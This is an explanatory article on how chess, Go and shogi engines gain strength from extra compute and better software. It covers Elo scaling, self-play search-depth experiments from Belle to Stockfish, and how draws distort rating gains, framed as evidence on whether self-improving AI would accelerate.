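# Returns to Compute and Research in Chess, Go and Shogi Engines, and What They Imply for Self-Improving AI

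## How engine strength and compute are measured

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game. The best engines for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess, in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board) now play better than any human. Programmers have worked on chess engines since the 1950s, and throughout that time they have tested progress by having two programs play each other and adding up the points. This gives computer chess a longer numerical record than almost any other machine ability.

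People who try to forecast AI study the record of game engines for evidence about returns, meaning how much ability a machine gains from more computing power ("compute") and how much from better software. This evidence bears on the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves would make AI progress accelerate, and on the claim that progress would become much faster or jump past some threshold of ability or automation. Whether returns in game engines diminish depends a good deal on the unit of measurement.

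### Search and evaluation

Nearly all engines have two parts. The search plays through possible continuations from the current position, and the evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026), traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A node is one position the search examines. A ply is one move by one side, so a search of ten plies looks five moves ahead for each player.

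Most chess engines search with the alpha-beta method, which builds on minimax, the assumption that each side will always pick the move that is best for itself. A typical middlegame position has 35 legal moves, so a full search to ten plies would end in about 2.8 million billion positions. Alpha-beta gets the same answer from far fewer. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3, then finds that the opponent has a reply to a second move that holds it to 2. The second move is worse than the first whatever the other replies lead to, so the engine skips them. If the engine always tries the best move first, the number of final positions falls to roughly the square root of the full count, here about 105 million. Plaat reports that strong programs come close to that because the first move they try is the best one at more than 90 per cent of nodes.

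Modern engines also skip moves that look bad. The developers of Stockfish, the open-source program that dominates engine championships, describe a search that deepens one ply at a time, cuts off unpromising branches, searches doubtful ones to a reduced depth and extends important ones. At a nominal depth of 50, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. At that rate, doubling the nodes adds 1.7 plies, compared with 0.4 for a perfect alpha-beta search with 35 moves per position, though the 1.7 plies cover far fewer moves. The depth gained from a doubling therefore depends on the software as well as the game, which makes depth a poor unit of compute.

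Go resisted this approach. A position offers around 200 moves, and nobody found a fast evaluation function that worked. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, builds its tree one path at a time. Each pass (a visit, or playout) runs down the tree to a position not yet in it, adds that position, estimates who is winning there and sends the result back up the path, where every position keeps a count of its visits and wins. On the way down, the usual rule picks the move with the highest value of

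$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $w$ is the number of wins in $n$ visits to that move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position before it, and $c$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well so far, the right-hand one those that the search has neglected. Early programs got their estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go from games against itself, uses a neural network instead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that the two kinds of search also treat mistakes differently. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores below a position, so errors in the evaluation tend to cancel, while alpha-beta carries the biggest errors up to the root.

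Experts used to write an engine's evaluation function by hand, as a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and king safety. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of the engine's hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish now relies on NNUE, a small neural network first used in shogi. NNUE takes less than a microsecond to evaluate a position on an ordinary processor.

Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, lists three ways to get stronger at chess: look at more moves, look at better moves, or judge them better. Extra compute directly helps only with the first, while the other two depend mostly on software.

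### Counting compute

Nodes are the obvious unit of compute, and they work well for comparisons within one engine but are misleading between engines. Silver and colleagues report that when AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, it examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of the 100 games. AlphaZero used far more computation on each node and got far more information from it.

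Testers therefore often fix the time instead. A time control sets how long each side may think, commonly as a base time plus an increment for each move. Stockfish's developers, for example, fit their model of winning chances to games at 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Humans play far more slowly. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, rates a game with a player rated 2400 or above only if each side has at least 120 minutes for 60 moves. How much an engine can search in a given time also depends on the processor. On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, several times the speed of the Stockfish version that played AlphaZero. The volunteers behind the CCRL, a set of long-running engine rating lists, adjust for this by scaling their time controls to one reference chip, an Intel i7-4770K, according to Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating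 Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

Engines that learn use compute for training as well as for choosing moves during a game. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, then played its matches on a machine with four. Doubling training compute is a different experiment from doubling thinking time, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from both.

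### The Elo scale

Strength has a standard unit, the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $D$ points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For $D = 70$ the power of ten comes to 0.67, and $E$ to 0.60. An engine with a lead of 70 Elo should thus take about 60 points from a match of 100 games. The official table of FIDE, which uses a slightly different curve, also gives 0.60 for leads of 69 to 76 points.

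Only differences between Elo ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool of players changes no prediction. Ratings from separate pools are therefore not comparable. For the same reason, Stockfish's developers call it almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, since a human would first have to score a handful of draws and wins against it. The scale also assumes that strength is transitive. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings are worthless because strength is not transitive. Draws also distort the scale by pulling the ratings of strong chess engines together.

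By the formula above, the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is $10^{D/400}$. If no games are drawn, this ratio is the stronger player's odds of winning. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses an equivalent definition in which each player has a strength, the odds are the ratio of the two strengths, and Elo is strength on a logarithmic scale. A game is then like a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and one ticket is picked to decide the winner.

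### When returns diminish

Call the rating that an engine gains from twice the compute its Elo per doubling, and suppose that this is a constant, $k$. Rating then grows with the logarithm of compute. Give one copy of an engine $x$ times the compute of another. That is $\log_2 x$ doublings, so its lead is $D = k\log_2 x$, and its odds are

$$10^{D/400} = x^{k/120.4}$$

because $400 \times \log_{10} 2 = 120.4$. The odds grow as a power of compute, and $k$ sets the exponent.

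| Elo per doubling | Exponent | Expected score with 2× compute | Odds with 10× compute | Compute needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 10 to 1 | 10× |
| 70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 3.8 to 1 | about 52× |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.8 to 1 | about 10,000× |

At 120 Elo per doubling of compute, the odds of winning are proportional to compute, so returns measured by odds do not diminish. Jones describes a toy model with exactly this property, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Jones found a result close to this in the connection game Hex, where an agent won about two thirds of its games against an opponent with half its compute. However, the fitted slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute is about 150 Elo per doubling, which means the odds grow faster than compute. For Connect Four and Pentago,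 two other small board games, Neumann and Gros found that the odds grow as compute to the power of 0.55, or 66 Elo per doubling.

The engine in the middle row gains a constant 70 Elo per doubling of compute, but its returns diminish when measured per node or by score. Going from 1 million nodes per move to 2 million adds 70 Elo, the next million adds 41, and a million more on top of 100 million adds just 1. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 233 Elo, but the engine's score against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start rises by less each time as it approaches 100 per cent. It scores 79 per cent with ten times the compute, 94 per cent with a hundred times and 98 per cent with a thousand times.

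None of these measures is the right one in general. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper bound, such as win rate, but need not close on strength. The paper uses chess as its example. A cheap smartphone now beats a world champion, so the extra compute of a top machine is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it still matters to someone who wants to beat the best other engine. Very long odds deserve some suspicion because testers rarely observe them directly and mostly infer them by chaining together matches between players of similar strength.

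A constant Elo gain per doubling of compute is an idealisation for chess. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, an online post that offered prizes for experiments on old and new engines, one tester estimated the gain at about 300 Elo per doubling with very little compute, about 70 in the range where engines usually run, and about 30 after some ten doublings. If those figures are right, the exponent falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and returns diminish even per doubling.

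### Three kinds of return, and the claims that need them

Elo per unit of compute is the Elo gained from one more second, node or processor. It matters to anyone with a fixed budget, and it is the right measure for testing the claim that adding hardware to existing software is poor value. It is a very poor guide to the pace of AI progress, because it falls steeply even when every doubling of compute brings the same gain.

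Elo per doubling is a suitable measure when compute grows by multiples. If hardware doubles every two years and each doubling adds 70 points, ratings rise by 35 points a year for as long as both trends last. We can use the same measure to estimate the lead a developer would gain by suddenly acquiring ten times as many chips as a rival.

Software gain per unit of research compares an engine's improvement with the programmers' work and test games that went into it. The improvement is easiest to state as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match it. For instance, Stockfish 17 lets a user analyse at least 6 times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, so the software improvement is equivalent to at least 2.6 doublings of hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that this factor depends on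 the level of play at which it is measured, because programmers design new engines for new machines.

The claim about self-improving AI depends on this last return. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains in ability speed up the research that improves it further. Chess engines don't do this, since playing at a rating of 3600 does not help an engine write a better version of itself. But their records can be used to estimate how much research each further improvement takes. If improvements become harder to find faster than better systems can speed up the search for them, the process slows down. On the usual measure, it accelerates by itself only if r, the percentage gain in software efficiency from one per cent more research, is above 1. Elo per doubling cannot substitute for r. The claim also depends on how much research an AI system of a given ability can do,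 which the game records don't show.

In one of its two senses, a "threshold" is a point where ability itself jumps above its earlier trend, either at some amount of compute or with some insight. Ratings provide a direct test, because a jump would appear as a step in a plot of Elo against compute or years. Jones looked for such jumps in Hex and found smooth curves, though he cautioned that a game with such simple rules might be a special case.

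The other idea is a threshold where growth goes from slowing to accelerating. If software efficiency doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes a tenth longer than the one before (13.2 months, then 14.5), progress continues but slows. If AI takes over enough of the research that each doubling instead takes a tenth less time (10.8 months, then 9.7), progress accelerates. Continued without limit, that series would fit infinitely many doublings into ten years, so something would have to stop it. Ability does not jump at the threshold, and a plot of it against time on a logarithmic scale would look almost straight there. Conversely, a single idea can raise an engine by 200 Elo in a month without changing its later rate of improvement. Smooth curves like those in Hex are therefore evidence against a jump in ability, but not against a shift from slowing to accelerating growth.

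## Giving one chess engine more search

The simplest way to measure how much extra search helps is to have an engine play a copy of itself that searches further. Both copies have the same evaluation function and the same rules for skipping moves, so any difference in score comes from the extra search or from luck. Ken Thompson ran the first matches of this kind around 1980 with Belle, a machine with purpose-built chess hardware that was then the world computer chess champion.

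### Belle

In Thompson's first experiment, Belle played 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points against the 4-ply copy, and the 4-ply copy scored 5.5 against the 5-ply copy. By the Elo formula, the deeper side led by 241 and 168 points. The average over all five matches was 246 Elo per ply. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon then played every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, 300 games in all, and got an average of 217 Elo per ply.

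Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had compared the speeds and tournament results of different chess programs, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If searching one more ply takes 5.5 times as many nodes (2.46 doublings), this rule predicts a gain of about 250 Elo per ply. Condon and Thompson reported that Belle followed the predicted line from 4 to 6 plies but fell below it at greater depths, where its rating was above about 2000. On the same assumption about nodes, the second experiment's 217 Elo per ply comes to 88 per doubling. In a 2005 interview, Thompson remembered the curve as flattening towards a limit, but said that Belle had still been on the steep part and that he couldn't tell where the curve would level off.

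Matches of 20 games can't settle the question. If a player scores a fraction $w$ of the points in $n$ games, the standard error of that fraction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

The 5-ply copy scored 14.5 points out of 20, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for its true score runs from 53 to 92 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 20 to 430 Elo. The fall above 2000 may well have been real, but it is small compared with this uncertainty.

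### The dispute over deeper search

Over the next fifteen years, other programmers repeated Thompson's matches with their own engines, with conflicting results. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects these results. Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk gained between 195 and 232 Elo per ply. TechMate, which got more time instead of more depth, gained 156 per doubling, and Zugzwang, which got more processors, gained 109. The TechMate matches hinted at a declining gain. Zugzwang showed no decline over nine doublings, and the deeper copies of The Turk scored slightly better from 6 plies upwards. Most of these matches had between 16 and 80 games. Heinz calculated the error bars and found that he could not distinguish a declining gain from a constant one in any of the experiments. He estimated that doing so would take at least 1,000 games per match.

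In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued that the returns to extra search do diminish in chess, but that the decline is hard to see. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply clearly brought less than the last, while in chess the deeper side kept scoring about 80 per cent. They argued that chess programs searching up to 9 plies still make so many errors that there are always plenty for an extra ply to correct. In a newsgroup discussion that Uski started, Junghanns explained that winning percentages alone did not support the paper's conclusion, and that the significant evidence came from other measures. He added that the less a program knows about chess, the later the decline sets in. Heinz doubted that the other measures would survive a rigorous test.

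Newborn had meanwhile thought of a way to measure the benefit of deeper search without playing games. A program searches a set of positions to greater and greater depth, and the experimenter counts how often an extra ply changes its choice of move. If the new choice is usually better, frequent changes mean that deeper search still helps. In 1997 Newborn and Robert Hyatt had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. Its preferred move changed in 15 to 17 per cent of positions at each step from 9 plies to 14, and the rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz (1998) repeated the test with his own program, DarkThought, and also found changes in about 16 per cent of searches at 11 to 14 plies.

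The changes do become rarer over the first few plies. In the set's 106 opening positions, DarkThought changed its chosen move in 51 per cent of cases at 3 plies, 25 per cent at 9 and 13 per cent at 14 (Heinz 1999, *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*). For Crafty the figures were 49, 23 and 20 per cent. With so few positions, the last figure for each program is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the results don't show whether the rate had levelled off.

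Even a steady rate of changes would not mean steady returns. Only 30 to 50 per cent of the new choices were moves that the program had never chosen at a shallower depth, and the rest were returns to earlier choices. Heinz (1999) notes in *Experimental Results* that when a program returns to its choice of two or three plies before, there are typically several good moves with nearly equal scores. Switching among such moves hardly affects the result of a game.

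Later studies of this kind were much larger. Steenhuisen searched 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies, and Guid and Bratko ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. Guid and Bratko found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends on how good the position is for the side to move, the phase of the game and the quality of the engine's evaluation function. That may partly explain why small test sets had given such different answers.

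The games that settled the matter for chess were Heinz's own. He had Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time, play itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies, with one side always a ply ahead. His first report had between 1,050 and 3,000 games per match. He later brought every match up to 3,000, and Haworth, in *Self-Play*, lists the final results:

| Depths in plies | Deeper side wins | Draws | Deeper side loses | Elo gained |
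|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

The gain halves between 7 plies and 12. Heinz claimed 95 per cent confidence that it was smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. Haworth showed that he had been too cautious. A draw lies between a win and a loss, so a match with many draws has a less variable score than the simple formula implies. If a fraction $d$ of the games are draws, the standard error is

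$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w) - d/4}{n}}$$

This puts the measured gain of 169 Elo at 7 plies within about 10 points of the true value, and the gain of 84 Elo at 12 plies within about 8. Haworth is more than 99.9 per cent confident that the gain declines over the whole range. But the results of some neighbouring matches are too close to tell apart, and the gain seems to have risen at the first step.

These are gains per ply. Converting them to gains per doubling of nodes requires a guess about how many times more nodes each extra ply needed. The programmer Ed Schröder remembers a factor of three or four for engines of the early 1990s. If that was true of Fritz, it gained 85 to 107 Elo per doubling at 7 plies and 42 to 53 at 12.

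### Doubling the nodes

Later testers avoided this conversion by fixing the number of nodes searched per move. The most complete series comes from a 2013 experiment with Houdini 3, then one of the leading engines. Each match paired two copies of the engine, one with twice as many nodes per move as the other.

| Nodes per move | Elo gained | Expected score of the side with more nodes |
|---|---|---|
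| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 0.85 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 0.83 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 0.77 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 0.74 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 0.71 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 0.69 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 0.68 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 0.66 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 0.63 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 0.61 |

Eleven doublings of search, a 2,048-fold increase, added 1,920 Elo in total. The gain never rose from one doubling to the next, and on average each doubling added 13 per cent less than the one before. A gain of 120 Elo doubles the odds of winning. The gain per doubling fell below that at roughly half a million nodes per move, so from there on each doubling of search less than doubled the odds.

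An experimenter who wanted to match Stockfish 8 to the home computers of the 1990s ran a similar series by starting with a fast machine and repeatedly halving its compute. The curve has the same shape, steep at very low node counts and flat at high ones. But the gain per doubling fell below 70 Elo at about 1 million nodes per move for Stockfish and only after 4 million for Houdini, so the two engines evidently gain strength from extra nodes at different rates.

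The smallest gain in the Stockfish 8 series came at the top, where the engine gained 14 Elo with 90 seconds against 45. That match had only 100 games. If half of them were draws, Haworth's formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about −34 to +63 Elo, which narrowly excludes the customary 70 Elo per doubling but is compatible with any gain from zero to 60. Matches in the lower part of the series had 1,000 games each, which cuts the uncertainty to about 15 Elo either way, and the curve was still visibly jagged. Measuring a gain of this size to within 5 Elo would take about 9,000 games.

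### More time for Stockfish

Stockfish's developers have better data on long thinking times. In a 1,000-game match, a copy with 480 seconds plus 4.8 seconds per move beat a copy with an eighth of that time by 218 ± 16 Elo, or about 73 Elo for each of the three doublings. The games ran on one processor core and probably used a later version than Stockfish 8, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, they make the 14 Elo look more like a chance low result from a noisy match than a sign that returns had nearly vanished.

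At 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, the developers estimated the gain from eight times the thinking time indirectly. A copy running eight threads (parallel streams of computation, usually one per core) beat a single-threaded copy by 327 Elo and lost by 66 Elo to a single-threaded copy with eight times as long to think. Adding the two differences gives a gain of about 393 Elo.

They also held tournaments between Stockfish versions 7 to 15 at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. Each version entered twice, once with normal time and once with 20 per cent more. An extra 20 per cent is 0.263 of a doubling. The table converts these results and two others to the same unit.

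| What changed | Base time per side | Elo | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more time, Stockfish 7 | 5 s | 38 | 145 |
| 20% more time, Stockfish 15 | 5 s | 25 | 93 |
| 8 times the time | 10 s | about 393 | 131 |
| 8 times the time | 60 s | 218 | 73 |
| 8 threads instead of 1 | 10 s | 327 | 109 |
| 8 threads instead of 1 | 60 s | 179 | 60 |
| 46% fewer nodes per second, 2023 version | 60 s | −68 | 76 |

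The last row comes from an early development version of Stockfish 17, dated August 2023. The developers switched off a shortcut that lets the engine update its neural network's calculation after each move instead of starting afresh. This changed only the engine's speed, so the loss in strength measures the effect of 0.89 of a doubling in speed.

Games between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 give a lower figure, because the extra time goes to the weaker of two different versions. Version 14 was 165 Elo behind when both had 10 seconds and 42 behind when it had 40 seconds to version 17's 10, a gain of 62 Elo per doubling. Raising version 14's time from 60 to 240 seconds while version 17 kept 60 gained 38 Elo per doubling. These games started from openings that favor one side. With more balanced openings, the gains were 49 and 26 Elo per doubling, respectively.

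Self-play does not always exaggerate the gain from more search. One tester had the engine Gaviota play 2,000 games against ten other engines at each of four time controls, the shortest being one minute plus one second per move. The three successive doublings added 83, 85 and 77 Elo. In the forum discussion *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the engine Komodo, uses public rating lists to compare its 64-bit and 32-bit versions, which were identical except that the 64-bit version ran almost exactly twice as fast. The faster version was rated about 90 Elo higher in blitz games. With ten times as long to think, its lead averaged 71 Elo over seven releases, ranging from 62 to 82.

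### How fast the gain shrinks

In the same discussion Kai Laskos, an independent tester, fitted a rule of thumb to these figures and his own. If an engine has $t$ seconds per move on one modern core, doubling its time adds about

$$100 \times t^{-0.15}$$

By this rule, each doubling adds 10 per cent less Elo than the last. The programmer John Stanback had guessed the same percentage in the discussion that Uski began, before anyone had reliable data.

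The measured declines are slightly steeper. *Doubling of time control*, another forum discussion, reports self-play matches in which Komodo gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo from eight successive doublings of its time, starting at 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move. The gain fell by about 14 per cent per doubling, compared with 13 for Houdini. Stockfish's developers found that making the engine 1 per cent faster added 2.1 Elo at 10 seconds and 1.43 at 60. Those figures convert to 146 and 100 Elo per doubling, which also implies a fall of 14 per cent. The gain therefore shrank by between an eighth and a seventh with each doubling in three engines that had different authors and different units of search.

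If that pattern continued forever, Houdini would gain only about 550 Elo beyond 4 million nodes per move, however long it searched. Some limit must exist, since nothing can improve on perfect play, but estimates of it depend heavily on the choice of curve. One participant in *Doubling of time control* fitted an S-shaped function to the Komodo series and got a ceiling less than 100 Elo above the longest time tested. A curve in which the gain falls by a constant 14 per cent with each doubling fits the same eight numbers somewhat better and puts the ceiling 320 Elo above that time.

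Past forecasts of a limit have done badly. Stanback's table, which started from a rating of 2200 at 1,000 nodes a second, implied that ratings could never pass 2900. Engines passed that level long ago, with better software as well as faster machines. *time odds matches*, a web page about games between Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, describes a 1990s belief that top engines would draw every game once they reached 14 plies. In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Laskos predicted that a doubling would be worth 50 Elo by 2017. In 2020 he withdrew all his general statements about Elo per doubling, saying that the figure depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating method treats draws.

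The gain from doubling search doesn't visibly decline in every range. Alsakka (2026) kept a small neural network fixed and varied only the number of simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search. The first 800 simulations raised its rating from 2448 to 2734. Each doubling after that added about 55 Elo, with no sign of saturation up to 12,800 simulations, where the rating was 2967. That range covers only four doublings, so a 10 per cent fall in the gain at each step would be easy to miss. The gain per doubling is also much smaller than for alpha-beta engines at small node counts, perhaps because the network already plays well without search.

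### Why the gain shrinks

Extra search can help only if it changes the engine's move and the change matters. A game between two copies of Fritz lasted about 66 moves. If an extra ply changes 15 per cent of moves, as it did for Crafty and DarkThought, it changes about ten of the deeper side's moves per game. The share of moves changed hardly fell for those two programs between 9 and 14 plies, while Fritz's Elo gain from an extra ply fell by more than a third between 9 and 12 plies. If the programs are comparable, most of the decline must come from each change being worth less. A few plies are enough to expose the big mistakes, so deeper search more often decides between moves of nearly equal value.

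A better evaluation function should also reduce the gain from extra search, because it already captures some of what deeper search would find. Hitech and Lotech provided an early test. Lotech, which was Hitech with most of its chess knowledge removed, gained 232 Elo per ply against Hitech's 195, but each match had 16 games, too few for the difference to mean much. Stockfish's change to NNUE is a much better test. In the tournaments with a 20 per cent time bonus, versions 7 to 11 gained an average of 39 Elo from the bonus, or 149 per doubling. Versions 13 to 15, which use the neural evaluation, gained 27, or 102 per doubling. The gain fell by about the same amount with two other sets of openings. It fell even though the neural network made the engine slower, which should have made extra time more valuable. A 2023 version searched about 1.3 million nodes a second, compared with 2.3 million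 for the last version with a hand-written evaluation on the same model of processor. However, the later versions are also stronger in other ways, and more frequent draws could account for some of the fall.

Better pruning, however, increases the gain from doubling the search. Jouni Uski was surprised that a doubling still added 70 Elo when engines were 1,000 points stronger than twenty years before. Schröder's explanation was that older programs needed three or four times as many nodes for each further ply, while newer ones needed only one and a half to two times as many. A doubling adds 0.55 of a ply at a factor of 3.5 and 1.24 plies at a factor of 1.75. Each ply adds less strength than it used to, but the engine gains more than twice as many plies per doubling.

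Limited memory can make the gain from extra search shrink, for reasons that have little to do with chess. An engine stores the positions it has searched in a hash table to avoid searching them again, and a longer search fills the table. Stockfish's developers found that at 60 seconds per side, a 16-megabyte table was as good as a 64-megabyte one, but at 240 seconds, the engine was 21 Elo weaker with 16 megabytes than with 256. A tester who quadruples the time but keeps the 16-megabyte table would therefore underestimate the gain by about 10 Elo per doubling. Heinz gave both sides 32 megabytes at every depth, which treated them equally but may have made his curve fall a little more steeply.

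Programmers may also have tuned their engines to the time limits they test at. Stockfish's developers test most changes in games with 10 or 60 seconds per side, and a search rule that works well in those games might not be the best one for games with an hour per side. None of these experiments isolates the effect of this tuning.

Doubling the number of cores helps less than doubling the time, because parallel threads duplicate some of each other's work. At 60 seconds, eight threads gave Stockfish 82 per cent of the Elo it got from eight times the time. If the gain is spread evenly over the three doublings, that is about 2.5 doublings, so eight cores were equivalent to one core with 5.5 times the time. The loss shrinks as games get longer. In a later test with a budget of 240 million nodes per game, 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes as one thread to play equally well. The developers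 extrapolated that more than 300 threads could be at least 80 per cent efficient at the time controls of engine championships. Parallel search therefore can't explain why gains flatten at long thinking times, and Stockfish's gains also flatten on a single thread.

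## How draws and rating methods change the curve

The shrinking gains of Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish are all measured in Elo, which counts a draw as half a win. Copies of a chess engine draw with each other more often as they search further, and each extra draw pulls the score towards 50 per cent. The Elo gain per doubling of search could therefore fall even if the extra search helped as much as before.

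### How draws shrink a lead

Let $d$ be the fraction of games that end in draws and $p$ the stronger side's share of the wins. Its score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-d)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so draws scale down its lead over 50 per cent by a factor of $1-d$. Suppose the stronger side always wins four games for each one it loses.

| Draws | Wins | Losses | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
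| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 241 |
| 30% | 56% | 14% | 0.71 | 156 |
| 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.62 | 85 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.53 | 21 |

In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, H. G. Muller warned that the falling gain from faster hardware might be an artefact of draws. Adam Hair had already matched copies of the engine Gaviota against copies with twice as many nodes per move, and he calculated each result with and without the draws. With draws, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 Elo at 2,000 nodes per move to 124 at 128,000. Without them, it fell only from 265 to 245. These figures imply that draws rose from about 21 per cent of games to 44 per cent.

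A gain of 245 Elo from doubling the nodes multiplies the odds of winning a decisive game by four. On this scale, Gaviota was far from the point where doubling the nodes less than doubles the odds.

Hair mentioned that Kai Laskos had also found a ratio of about four wins to one loss for Houdini. That ratio can't have held for the whole Houdini 3 series, because the first gain of 303 Elo requires at least 5.7 wins per loss. But if the ratio had fallen to four by the last doubling, a draw rate of 63 per cent would produce the 79 Elo measured there. Draws could therefore account for most, but not all, of the decline in Houdini's gains.

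### Rating on wins and losses alone

In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass (2021) suggested treating a draw as an unfinished game that the players replay until one of them wins. Larry Kaufman replied that such ratings are called WILO, for wins and losses, and that differences between them don't shrink with longer thinking time and might even grow. When Ed Schröder recalculated a rating list without draws, Stockfish 13 came out 449 points above Stockfish 11. In Computer Chess Index (2026), a separate list that uses ordinary Elo, the two versions are 151 points apart at 60 seconds a side.

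Leaving out draws makes ratings less precise. Stockfish 13 lost only 46 of its 1,203 decisive games, so its WILO rating depends heavily on those few losses and has an error margin of 51 points.

It also introduces a bias. Suppose that the stronger side's margin varies from game to game around an average of half a standard deviation, and that a side wins only if the margin in its favour passes some threshold. With a threshold of half a standard deviation, 34 per cent of games are drawn, and the stronger side's lead is 124 Elo if draws are counted and 199 if they are excluded. With a threshold of two standard deviations, 93 per cent are drawn, and the same average margin gives a lead of 21 Elo if draws are counted and 413 if they are excluded. The gap widens because, at a high threshold, only games with an unusually large margin have a winner, and the stronger side wins the great majority of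 those.

If real games work anything like this, Elo overstates a decline when draws become more common, and WILO understates it. In that case, Hair's nearly flat figures don't show that the benefit of extra search stayed constant.

### Counting pairs of games

Engine testers usually play each opening twice, with the sides swapped. Many start from unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win. Muller had suggested such positions as a way to reduce draws, because playing even slightly better should then change the result.

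Stockfish's developers combine this with a measure that they call normalized game-pair Elo. If $n_x$ is the number of pairs in which an engine scores $x$ points out of 2, its lead is

$$100\log_{10}\frac{2n_{2} + n_{1.5}}{2n_{0} + n_{0.5}}$$

The measure excludes pairs of games that finish 1–1. In some of these pairs both games are draws, and in others each engine wins with the side that the opening favours, so excluding them removes most of the effect of draws and lopsided openings. The measure uses a multiplier of 100 instead of the usual 400, so its points are not interchangeable with Elo points.

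The developers' wiki page *Useful data* reports a match between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, with 35,840 game pairs for each set of openings. At 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 17 led by 164 Elo from unbalanced openings and by 72 from ordinary ones. The share of pairs that were tied was 15 per cent with unbalanced openings and 62 per cent with ordinary ones. In normalized game-pair Elo, the leads were 221 and 205, so the lead from unbalanced openings was only 8 per cent larger, compared with 2.3 times as large in ordinary Elo.

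Whether version 17's lead over version 14 shrinks or grows in longer games depends on the measure. From ordinary openings, the lead was 108 Elo at 10 seconds a side and a third smaller at 60 seconds. In normalized game-pair Elo, it grew by a third, from 155 to 205, and version 14 also needed a larger multiple of version 17's time to match it. From unbalanced openings, the Elo lead barely changed, going from 165 to 164. Those openings also limit the lead, because an engine that always wins with the better side and always draws with the worse one scores 75 per cent, which is 191 Elo. At 60 seconds, 81 per cent of the pairs ended that way.

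On Computer Chess Index, which uses ordinary openings, Stockfish gained 521 Elo from version 8 to version 18 at 8 seconds a side, but 348 at 60 seconds and 356 at 144 seconds. The site's gaps between versions 14 and 17 are 113 Elo at 8 seconds and 61 at 60 seconds, close to the 108 and 72 that the developers found under similar conditions. By the pair measure, however, version 17's advantage grows with thinking time, so the smaller Elo gains in slower games are probably due to draws and are poor evidence that newer software helps less when an engine has more time.

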